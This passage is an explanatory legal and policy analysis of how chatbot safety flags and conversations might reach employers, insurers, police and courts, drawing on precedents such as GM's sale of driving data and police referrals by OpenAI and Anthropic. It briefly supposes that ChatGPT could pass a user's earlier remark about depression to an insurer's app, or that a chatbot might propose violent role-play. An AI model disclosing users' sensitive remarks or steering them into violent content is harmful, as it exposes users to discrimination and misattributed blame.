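Employers may also be able to see conversations in employees' personal AI accounts. For an extra charge, Purview can collect conversations with outside AI applications from employees' browser and network activity, which may include those in a personal ChatGPT account opened on a work computer. Roughly half of US states forbid employers to demand the passwords to employees' personal online accounts, though some of these laws cover only social media. These laws don't help much if the employer's own software copied the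 message as the employee typed it.

### Dismissals over chats and private messages

Sam Illingworth, in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (September 2026), found no proven case of an employer disciplining someone over the contents of an enterprise AI tool. Two months later, a Dutch case came close. According to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026), an employer examined the work laptop of a consultant on sick leave, found ChatGPT conversations about negotiating severance, and dismissed him on the spot. A court ruled that using the laptop during sick leave was blameworthy but not serious enough for instant dismissal, and awarded him £6,517.42.

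In this case, an employer used AI conversations in a decision about someone's job. But the conversations were part of a negotiating plan, and no classifier had flagged them. The employer had the laptop, so it didn't need OpenAI's cooperation.

The ruling is only moderately reassuring for employees. It depended on how serious the conduct was, so a more damaging conversation might have justified the dismissal. The award was also far smaller than the severance the consultant had been discussing with ChatGPT.

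Another Dutch court examined more closely how the employer had obtained its evidence. In July 2026 a judge in The Hague set aside a dismissal based on covert analysis of an employee's login and logout times, according to Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal*. The judge found that the employer had no adequate legal basis under the GDPR and could have used less intrusive means, and that absence from the company network doesn't prove that someone wasn't working. Likewise, a flag on a worrying message doesn't prove that its writer is unfit for work.

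The Hague ruling allows monitoring if the employer has a concrete reason, informs staff beforehand and chooses the least intrusive method. An employer that announces its Purview policy would meet the requirement to inform staff, but it would be hard to show that reviewing every AI conversation is the least intrusive method.

The compensation in such cases can be small. A restaurant company in Haarlem dismissed two chefs after finding criticism of the business in their private WhatsApp messages, and a judge ordered it to pay them €2,000 each for violating their privacy, according to DutchReview's *Dutch boss reads employees’ private texts, judge orders him to pay €2,000*. An employer that badly wants to dismiss someone might be willing to pay that much.

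American employees generally have less protection than the Dutch consultant did. In nearly every US state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids, so a court would not normally ask whether the conduct was serious enough to justify dismissal. The employee would have to identify a specific law the employer had broken, such as the ban on disability discrimination.

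### How General Motors' driving data reached insurers

General Motors (GM) launched OnStar in 1996 so that drivers could summon help. A module in the car connected them to a representative, who could pass information to first responders in an emergency. By 2015 some cars had much faster mobile connections, and a GM executive told investors that these made "such a difference in how much data we can get into the car". The FTC's *Complaint* quotes the remark and describes most of these events. GM settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

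Customers usually enrolled at the dealership, on a series of screens. Anyone who tried to decline OnStar's terms saw a warning that all services would stop working, including automatic crash response. The next screen had a single "I Accept" button for two unrelated features. One sent alerts about theft and maintenance problems such as low tyre pressure. The other, Smart Driver, recorded how people drove, supposedly so they could assess their own habits. Nobody could have the alerts without the tracking. The closing summary listed the alerts but omitted Smart Driver. GM also told dealers to describe Smart Driver as a kind of maintenance notification.

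In December 2016 GM agreed to send Smart Driver users' names, addresses and driving records to Verisk, and in August 2019 it signed a similar contract with LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people and sell them to businesses making decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. The records covered hard braking, acceleration and speeds above 80 miles per hour. LexisNexis also received time stamps and seat-belt use, according to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*.

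The brokers used each car's identification number to link the events to a person, then sold insurers reports that typically covered six months of driving. Some drivers lost their insurance and others paid higher premiums. Many did not know until then that GM was tracking them.

GM collected location data under a separate programme, which it first ran on selected cars for internal purposes. By 2018, the FTC alleges, the programme's main purpose was "data monetization", a phrase from GM's own privacy assessments. The programme recorded a car's position every three seconds, precisely enough to follow one vehicle as it circled a hospital car park. It grew from about 500,000 vehicles to about nine million because a contract with a buyer required the expansion. This is a fairly clear case of function creep, and it shows that a buyer can lead a company to collect more data, as well as affect how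 the data is used afterwards.

The *New York Times* exposed the sales to insurers in March 2024. GM ended Smart Driver less than two months later, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Texas sued GM that summer, alleging that the company had pressured drivers to enrol by telling them they would otherwise lose certain safety features. US senators Wyden and Markey wrote to the FTC that Honda and Hyundai had also confirmed giving drivers' data to Verisk.

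The FTC finalised its order against GM in January 2026 but did not fine the company. For five years, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies. For the order's full 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency responders.

Several terms of the FTC's *Decision and Order* would suit safety flags. The order covers data that an algorithm derives from the original records, so GM cannot evade it by selling a score based on braking events instead of the events themselves. GM must get separate consent for each unrelated feature, and it may not make a product worse for people who refuse unless the feature technically needs the data. It must also publish a schedule for deleting each type of data and keep the data no longer than its purpose requires. An AI company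 under a similar order could still send an urgent alert to a crisis service, but it could not use the alert feature to obtain consent for anything else.

The order is weaker on data GM has already shared. Like GoodRx and BetterHelp, GM only has to ask recipients to delete it, though it cannot share more with them until they confirm receiving the request. After five years, GM may share data with consumer reporting agencies again if drivers consent.

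California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026, for $12.75 million, subject to court approval. The state calls this its first case to enforce data minimisation (California Attorney General, *When It Comes to Data Privacy*, 2026). California's privacy law has required companies since 2023 to limit how they use, keep and share data. GM had kept driving data long after OnStar needed it to operate, and then sold it to the two brokers, even though its privacy policy stated that it sold no driving or location data.

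GM reportedly made about $20 million nationwide from these sales. The state's case covered hundreds of thousands of Californians, whose data probably brought in a modest part of that, so the penalty may well exceed what GM earned from them. That makes it a stronger deterrent than BetterHelp's payment, at least in California.

The same figure is a reason to doubt that AI companies would leave safety flags alone just because selling them would bring in little. GM's revenue in 2024 was about $187 billion, so it damaged its customers' trust for $20 million, or around 0.01% of a year's sales. The managers responsible for making money from data may have seen a good contract and given little weight to the risk for the rest of the business.

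California's investigators also found that the sales had not raised premiums in the state, probably because its insurance law forbids insurers to set rates using driving data. GM had broken its promises to Californians in much the same way as to everyone else, but in California a rule bound the insurers. The rule worked even though drivers didn't know about the sales and no regulator had yet stopped them. This is good evidence for the rules view. It is also evidence for putting the rules on recipients, since an insurer gains nothing by buying data it can't use.

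### What life insurers already buy

Life insurers already have good sources for estimating how long an applicant is likely to live. In the United States, an applicant typically signs a form authorising the insurer to obtain medical information. The insurer then sends the applicant's details to a service such as Milliman's IntelliScript, which searches the records of pharmacies and of the companies that manage prescription benefits. The service returns a list of drugs with doses, dates and prescribing doctors, and may add a risk score. The search can take minutes.

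The insurer may also request records from the applicant's doctors and consult MIB, an organisation through which insurers share coded information from earlier applications. If someone told one insurer about a heart condition but omits it when applying to another, the second insurer can discover the omission from MIB's code. MIB keeps its records for seven years. Its rules forbid insurers to reject someone because of a code alone, so they have to investigate further. If insurers ever obtained safety flags, a similar rule would be sensible, though a flag could still start an investigation.

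These sources give insurers less reason to want chatbot data. A prescription for lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, is much better evidence of a mental illness than a classifier's score. An insurer would learn most from a flag about people with no treatment history, some of whom may have confided in a chatbot because they didn't want a medical record.

Insurers could use the authorisation forms that applicants sign to obtain data from AI safety monitoring. HIPAA lets hospitals and pharmacies release records when a patient signs such a form, and it doesn't prevent an insurer from adding "providers of AI services" to the form. A person who needs life insurance to get a mortgage might sign without reading it. This is only a possibility, and an AI company could refuse the request.

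Insurers have also begun to sell through chatbots. Hughes (2026, *Aviva expands ChatGPT insurance app*) reported in June that Aviva had extended its app inside ChatGPT to life insurance quotes, two months after becoming the first major British insurer to launch one.

An app of this kind receives the details that ChatGPT selects to fulfil the user's request, plus some technical information such as language and approximate location. For a life insurance quote, those details would normally include age, smoking and the amount of cover. OpenAI's rules require developers to collect the minimum data and forbid them to reconstruct the full conversation. The design doesn't send safety flags to the insurer. However, because ChatGPT selects the details, it could pass on an earlier remark about depression if the remark seemed relevant to the quote.

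No insurer is known to have used safety telemetry. This is encouraging but weak evidence that none has, because such use can go unnoticed for years. Most drivers learned about GM's first contract with Verisk from a newspaper story published more than seven years later.

### US disability law and the genetic discrimination act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what an employer with at least 15 employees may ask about a person's health. Before making a job offer, the employer may not ask questions likely to reveal a disability. After an offer, but before the person starts work, it may ask almost any medical question if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. It can then withdraw the offer because of a disability only for reasons that are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Once the person is working, the employer may ask only medical questions that meet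 that same standard.

The ADA also covers questions that employers ask other people about a worker. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act in employment, treats asking an employee's doctor, relative or co-worker about a disability as a medical inquiry. Asking an AI company whether it had flagged an applicant for suicide risk would almost certainly count too. The main gap is the period after a job offer, when an employer could ask all new bus drivers about chatbot flags without breaching the ADA, although it would have trouble justifying a decision based on the answers.

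An employer might argue that a flagged person is dangerous. The ADA lets it exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable adjustment to the job would remove or sufficiently reduce. The employer has to assess that individual's present ability to do the work safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. A classifier score that is four years old and involved no examination of the person is far from meeting that standard. But the ADA does not generally stop an employer from disciplining someone for a recent, explicit threat against a colleague.

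The act also covers people whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment, unless the supposed impairment is both minor and expected to last six months or less. If a company rejects an applicant because of a false flag for suicide risk, she can argue that it treated her as mentally ill.

The ADA requires employers to keep medical information confidential if they obtained it through a medical inquiry, but courts have often declined to extend that duty to facts an employer learned in some other way. A leaked flag that the employer never asked for might fall outside the duty. The accountant's message to Copilot might too, if a court decided that a general search for misconduct was not a medical inquiry. A search for the word "suicide" looks much more like a medical inquiry. In either case, the employer is still prohibited from discriminating against her because of a disability, but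 she would have to show that the message influenced its decision.

The ADA does little to restrain life insurers. It lets them classify risks consistently with state law, as long as they don't use this as a pretext to evade the act. Many states require an insurer that charges disabled people more to justify the difference with sound actuarial principles or actual experience. Colorado also requires life insurers to test whether outside consumer data and the algorithms that use it discriminate unfairly. A life insurer that wanted to use flags would therefore need claims data showing that flagged customers die earlier, and no such data is known to exist.

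The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which is narrower than the ADA, protects information from only some recipients. It forbids employers and health insurers to use genetic information against people, but it does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Someone whose genetic test shows a high risk of Huntington's disease is protected when applying for a job, but a life insurer in most states can ask about the result and refuse cover. Florida closed much of this gap in 2020 by extending the ban to all three kinds of insurance.

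A safety flag is not itself genetic information, but the conversation behind it may contain some, because GINA's definition includes family medical history and people often tell chatbots about their families. If a user writes that her father and aunt both had bipolar disorder, an employer may not use that against her. An employer also may not seek such details, although the act excuses one that learns them inadvertently. A life insurer may use the same information unless state law forbids it.

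Health insurance is less of a concern in the United States because the Affordable Care Act generally bars insurers from refusing applicants or charging them more because of their health. As with driving data in California, that rule removes most of insurers' reason to want the information.

### What credit-reporting law adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) would probably apply if a data broker passed on safety flags. Congress passed the act in 1970 to regulate consumer reporting agencies. A broker that sold suicide-risk scores to employers would count as one even if it didn't call itself that.

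An employer that wanted such a report would have to tell the applicant so in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it would have to give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant could then dispute the score, and the broker would normally have 30 days to investigate. A driver rejected over a flag for violence would at least know about the flag, though their explanation might not be accepted.

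Insurers have fewer steps to follow. They generally don't need permission to order a report on an applicant, but they must notify the applicant if the report contributes to a refusal or a higher price. A consumer reporting agency may not include medical information in a report for an insurer unless the person consents. The act's definition of medical information covers information about mental health, whether it comes from a doctor or from the consumer, so a score computed from someone's own messages would probably qualify as medical information.

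The FCRA also stops agencies from reporting most negative information after seven years, which is as long as Anthropic may keep a safety score. The limit doesn't apply to reports for life insurance of $150,000 or more or for jobs paying at least $75,000 a year.

In practice, these rights do not reliably reveal to people that their data has been reused. *General Motors Faces Lawsuits for Allegedly Sharing Driver Data With Insurers*, by the comparison site Insurify, describes suits by drivers who allege that GM breached the FCRA by sending data through Verisk and LexisNexis. The act gave those drivers a right to see their files, but drivers are unlikely to ask for a file if they don't know that a broker keeps one on their driving. Similarly, in 2007 the FTC accused two vendors of prescription histories, Milliman and Ingenix, of failing to tell the insurers that bought their reports about the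 duty to notify applicants.

An AI company that dealt directly with an employer might avoid the FCRA. The act excludes reports that contain only information about the sender's own transactions or experiences with the person. Banks rely on this exclusion when they describe how a customer has handled an account. An AI company could argue that "we banned this user for violent content" is also a first-hand report. The argument is less convincing for a predicted suicide risk, which is a conclusion about the user's mind rather than a record of what happened on the account. Even so, an applicant could have fewer rights if the company sold flags directly to the employer than if it sold them through a broker, even though the flag and the employer's decision would be the same.

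### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work since February 2025. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing, so the European Commission's guidelines place the analysis of written text outside the ban. The ban therefore doesn't stop an employer from using AI to conclude from the accountant's messages that she is in despair.

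The Italian regulator's warning about Myndoor does not fit this interpretation well, because the software analyzes the wording of messages. The warning's other legal grounds, the GDPR and Italian employment law, are stronger because neither depends on whether the data is biometric.

The ban also has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which an employer might cite to justify monitoring forklift drivers for signs of a crisis. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly, and under its guidelines general monitoring of employees for burnout or depression does not qualify as a safety measure. A system that detects when a driver is dozing off does not need the exception, because the ban covers emotions and fatigue is a physical state.

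For text, the act's rules on "high-risk" systems matter more. Such systems include AI used to select job applicants, monitor workers or decide on promotion and dismissal, as well as AI used to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Providers must manage the systems' risks, check the quality of the data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and someone who receives a significant adverse decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

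Under one provision, a company that puts an AI system to a high-risk use it wasn't built for takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. An employer that adapted a chatbot's suicide detector to screen applicants would have to show that the detector was accurate enough for hiring, which its original maker had never tried to do.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law. After that date, the duties will apply only when an employer or insurer uses an AI system for the decision, so they may not cover a manager who reads one old flag and quietly chooses another candidate.

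## How safety data reaches police, courts and other state agencies

An employer cannot make an AI company reveal what an applicant typed at home, but police with a warrant can. The company may also contact the police on its own initiative. People involved in a lawsuit can demand chats through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents. US law sets different conditions for each of these three routes, so a user may be well protected against one and badly protected against another.

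### When a company may report a user

The main federal law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for early email and data-processing services. With exceptions, it generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from revealing their contents. Referrals depend on the emergency exception, under which a company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. A matching exception covers account records, such as the user's name and address.

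Because the test is good faith, a company that honestly mistakes a screenplay for a plan hasn't broken the law. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception would also allow a call to the police about a user's suicide risk, although OpenAI's published criteria concern harm to other people. The company may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency, which should exclude most of a long chat history. But the exception doesn't limit what recipients do with those communications. It doesn't require police to delete a message once the danger has passed, or stop them from showing it to a licensing office.

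A company's own terms can allow more disclosure than the act does. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's current privacy policy allows disclosure to the police that is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The act's emergency exception doesn't mention property, so where the act applies, Anthropic would need some other exception to report planned vandalism.

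Courts have not settled whether the act applies to chatbots. It protects data held by a processing service only if the provider's right to access the contents is limited to storage and processing. AI companies give themselves much wider rights, such as having staff read chats to improve their models. A court could decide that users who accept those terms lose the act's protection. State law and the company's own promises would then be the main limits on what the company can volunteer to the police.

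The act also distinguishes the contents of messages from other records, which a company may give to any private party, including an employer. A flag marked "possible suicidal intent" should count as contents, because the act defines contents to include information about a message's meaning. A record showing only that the company closed an account on a certain date probably doesn't. An AI company could therefore tell an employer that it had closed an applicant's account without breaching this act, though a state privacy law might still forbid it.

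### What police and litigants can compel

OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gives a US agency non-content information, and a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over conversations. To get a warrant, investigators have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. Many subpoenas don't need a judge's approval. OpenAI notifies the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone.

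The policy covers government agencies in general, so a medical licensing board that can issue subpoenas might use one to learn who owns an account. The board would be unlikely to get the conversations from the company, because it can't normally obtain a criminal search warrant. This legal barrier between chatbot records and fitness judgments doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. It is weaker if the police already have the conversations, because the board can ask the police for them.

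Police can also ask OpenAI, without a judge's approval, to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and then for another 90. So a chat that OpenAI would have deleted within 30 days can be kept for about six months if the request arrives before the chat is deleted.

In civil discovery, the demand usually goes to the user rather than the provider. The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts have generally refused to make providers give message contents to private litigants. But a judge can order people to produce documents they control, and users can download their own chats. A father in a custody dispute would therefore ask the mother, rather than OpenAI, for her ChatGPT history. He would get the conversations but probably not any safety flag on them, which the mother may never have seen.

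Safety scores are more likely to come out when the AI company is the defendant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The scores are evidence about what the company knew, and his family wants them made public. In another suit, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A plaintiff challenging that argument will naturally ask for the flags.

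### The order to keep deleted conversations

A lawsuit can also make a company keep data it had promised to delete. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The newspaper feared that users who had got around its paywall would delete the relevant chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to remove.

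The order covered the free and standard paid versions of ChatGPT, so it affected conversations from a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the case. At least one of them asked to intervene, and Wang refused. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, nor did it affect business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would not retain their data, since there was nothing to preserve.

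OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and it went back to deleting them within 30 days, but it continued to hold the data from April to September in a separate, restricted system. In January 2026, in a related dispute, a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Nobody is known to have used the preserved chats to judge a user. The episode still supports the no-record view, because a court order in a dispute about newspaper articles overrode a promise to delete chats after 30 days. Deletion after 30 days normally works, but a court can suspend it, so a short retention period protects users less than keeping no record at all.

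### What the published counts leave out

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 non-content, 146 content and 28 emergency requests from governments for January to June 2026. Its report for the second half of 2025 also includes the number of requests that led to disclosure.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
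|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (names, email addresses, payment details) | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content (what users typed, uploaded or received) | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for conversations nearly doubled from one half-year to the next, and non-content requests almost tripled. Demands under US national security law are separate, and OpenAI is allowed to report them only in broad ranges. The range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

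The table omits referrals because OpenAI makes them without being asked. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about 67 a month. Police made emergency requests at roughly one-fourteenth of that rate in the first half of the year. The two figures cover different months, but the gap is large enough to suggest that in emergencies OpenAI approaches the police far more often than they approach OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. It may have had good reasons, such as badly prepared requests, but a user's exposure in an emergency seems to depend mostly on OpenAI's judgment.

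OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. The company also gave no figure for an earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the number.

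The most important missing figure for fitness judgments is the number of referrals in which police found no crime. If that was half of them, OpenAI would have created about 100 police files in three months on people who had committed no crime. The request counts omit civil subpoenas and don't show whether a disclosure included safety flags. This is hard to infer from OpenAI's definitions, because a classifier score is neither a payment detail nor something the user typed.

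Companies can send far more reports when the law requires them to. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse and penalises those that fail to do so. OpenAI sent the clearinghouse 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. A duty to report threats might produce far fewer, because software can match known abuse images fairly reliably but cannot identify violent intentions as reliably.

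OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It has committed to including anonymised examples and "relevant data", but not any particular figure. A count of referrals to police that led to no charge, with how long police kept each file, would be more useful than another total.

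### Tumbler Ridge

The looser approach to referrals followed a case that OpenAI did not report to police. In June 2025 its monitoring flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. Managers decided against it because the conversations did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

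On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and then died by suicide. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, at home, and five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It also discovered that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

In late February, after Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives, the company told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under its revised criteria. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police. In April, Altman apologised to the town and OpenAI published its flexible referral criteria. Canada's political response includes Bill C-34 and the proposals for a national reporting threshold, both described earlier. Families of victims have sued OpenAI.

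Perhaps OpenAI should have called the police, but nobody outside the company knows how many accounts it banned for similar conversations that June, or how many of their owners never hurt anyone. The case for a lower threshold for reporting users to the police depends on those numbers. If the shooter was one of 20 such users, most people would accept 19 unnecessary police visits for a chance of preventing the killings. If there were 20,000, the police could not have looked into them all properly.

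The police already knew about the shooter. They had been to the home several times over mental health concerns and had taken the shooter for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. About two years before the attack, they had seized guns from the house, which they later returned to their lawful owner. Police said they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, so keeping the other guns might not have prevented the school attack.

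The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened eight months after the ban. Although people usually cite the case as a failure to warn of an imminent attack, a referral in June 2025 would probably not have interrupted anything in progress. It could have given the police a reason to reassess whether this teenager should live in a house with guns, which is a fitness judgment that many people would want them to make. The case therefore supports the justified-reuse view more than a narrow exception for emergencies. It is also hard to reconcile with the Stored Communications Act, which allows disclosure only when the company believes that the danger requires it "without delay".

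### Arrests that began with a referral

According to an arrest report described by Constantin, a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff later said that she had described using AI like a "diary".

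Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under a Florida law against written threats to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026), and she faces up to 15 years in prison (IBTimes UK, *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years*, 2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November. No plea or verdict had been reported by early December.

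The word "diary" could matter to her defence because the Florida law applies to a threat that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted in McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). A paper diary in a drawer would not normally qualify, but prosecutors could argue that a Claude conversation does because Anthropic's staff may read it. If a court agreed, the safety monitoring would have both detected the alleged crime and supplied one of its elements, since without human review there might have been no other person to view the message. McArthur reports that at least two dozen children had been arrested under the same law in Lee County from the start of 2020, so the local authorities had used it readily before any chatbot was involved.

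Another Florida case rests on much more than chats. A man in Palm Beach County told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers, and would shoot her and then himself if she rejected him. He wrote that he had bought three guns. He was also harassing her with repeated calls and texts. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* says that OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reported the guilty plea in August. The man avoided prison under a plea deal. The referral may have saved the woman's life, and it is hard to object to it.

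The investment bank that employed him dismissed him after the arrest. The events began with a safety flag, but the bank presumably relied on the arrest and the charges and did not need OpenAI's records. This is probably the most realistic way for a flag to affect someone's job. Once police act on a referral, the result can become public, and the limits on disclosing health data or chat contents do not apply to a newspaper report of an arrest.

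Rijo relays a report that a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo talked with ChatGPT over two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and barred him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

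The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Palm Beach logs also held only the user's side, according to a newspaper report quoted by The Daily Wire. A deputy who read them found a pattern of "rehearsal and planning", and the user's conduct was consistent with that. In a less clear case, the chatbot might have proposed a violent role-play that the user went along with, and someone who read only the user's messages would wrongly conclude that the violent ideas were all the user's own.

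Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts the Lee County case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. Such cases are a poor guide to the roughly 200 referrals OpenAI made over the summer, because the press hears about arrests, and people whom officers visited and then left alone have little reason to publicise it.

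### Contact-tracing data in Singapore and Germany

During the pandemic, governments quickly collected a large amount of data meant to protect people. Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones running it exchanged anonymous codes over Bluetooth when they came close together, and kept a record for 25 days. If someone tested positive, they uploaded the record so that health officials could find their contacts. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured the public that the data was purely for contact tracing.

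In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. By then nearly 80% of residents had joined the programme, and the police had already sought the data in a murder investigation. Their power to do so came from Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, which lets the police order people and organisations to produce data needed for a case. The power predated the app, and no one had exempted the app from it. Balakrishnan admitted that he hadn't thought of the code when he gave his assurance.

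After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused it faced up to two years in prison. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted its data, except for the records from the murder case, which the police kept.

Balakrishnan seems to have made his promise sincerely, but a general power overrode it. An AI company's promise to use flags only for safety has the same weakness, since no company can exempt its records from a warrant. Singapore's later law is better evidence for the rules view. It came too late for people who had joined relying on the original promise, but it narrowed the police's access, and the data was eventually deleted.

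Germany already had a much stricter rule when its best-known case began. In the summer of 2020, police in several states had used the paper guest lists that restaurants kept for contact tracing. In response, the federal parliament banned the use of such data for any other purpose that November. The following year, the Luca app, a private product that many German states paid for, replaced the paper lists. Guests scanned a code when they entered a bar, and the app encrypted their details so that nobody could read them unless the venue and the health office both cooperated.

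In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, the police had the local health office pretend there had been an infection, so that the restaurant would release its guests' data from the contact-tracing app Luca. Officers then contacted 21 people. When journalists exposed this in January 2022, the prosecutors admitted there had been no legal basis and apologised. The state's data protection commissioner opened an inquiry. Luca's developers had done nothing wrong in this case, but the app had lost much of the public's trust, and several states did not renew their contracts.

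The German rule limited the data's use about as clearly as a rule can, but officials with an understandable aim still broke it. Encryption didn't stop them, because they deceived one of the two parties needed to decrypt the data. The rule still had an effect afterwards, because the prosecutors in Mainz had to apologise, while Singapore's government could defend its police as acting lawfully. Apps that kept no central list of contacts left the police much less data to request.

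The police in both countries wanted evidence about a particular death, and most of the people whose data they sought were possible witnesses. None of this involved a fitness judgment. Officials in Florida came much closer to judging what kind of person someone is when they used protective data.

### School and child-welfare records in Pasco County

The school district of Pasco County, north of Tampa, ran an early-warning system that sorted pupils by grades, attendance and behaviour so that teachers could help those who were falling behind. Because the county sheriff's office investigated reports of child abuse for the state, it also had access to child-welfare files, which were kept to protect children.

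In November 2020 the *Tampa Bay Times* revealed that the sheriff's office combined these records with its own to identify children who might become criminals. The office rated children as higher risk if they had poor grades, were often absent, had suffered abuse or had witnessed violence at home. The list contained 420 pupils, and neither they nor their parents knew about it. The sheriff's office replied that it used the list to offer mentoring and support.

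The office got the grades and attendance records under an agreement with the school district. Federal law generally requires a parent's consent before a school shares a pupil's records, but makes an exception for "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest. The district treated the sheriff's officers stationed in its schools as school officials. Privacy lawyers doubted that predicting crime was an educational interest, and the US Department of Education opened an investigation in 2021. The district then rewrote the agreement and cut off the officers' access to most of this information.

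The sheriff ran a second programme, which scored people on their criminal records, and repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of those who ranked highest, sometimes at night. The deputies fined families for things like overgrown grass. Four residents sued in 2021. In a settlement in December 2024, the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and promised not to restart the programme, which it had already ended. The lawsuit shows how a local police force treated people it had classified as likely offenders, though it did not concern the list of pupils.

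Pasco is the closest precedent for misusing a safety flag. Records made to get help for children in trouble became a reason to suspect them, and the worse a child's experiences had been, the more suspicious the child looked. Sharing the records probably seemed reasonable to those involved, since officers in schools do help pupils and the sheriff did investigate child abuse. A sheriff who received referrals from AI companies could in principle add them to a similar list, though no police force is known to have done this.

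### Custody, guns, commitment, immigration and licences

No published case shows that an AI company's safety flag determined child custody, gun ownership, involuntary commitment, immigration status or a licence. The Brazilian order comes closest on custody because it keeps a father from his son, but it is a condition of release in a criminal case, not a ruling on whether he is a fit parent. A family court may well consider the same conversations later.

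A referral leads most directly to a formal judgment when the question is whether someone may have guns. More than 20 US states let a court order the temporary removal of guns from someone who poses a serious danger. In Florida the police apply for the order, and a recent conversation about shooting people would be strong evidence. Separately, federal law bars anyone under indictment for a felony from acquiring a new gun, and someone convicted of a felony generally loses the right to own any. These federal rules would apply to the Lee County defendant because of the charge or a conviction, whatever happened to Anthropic's records.

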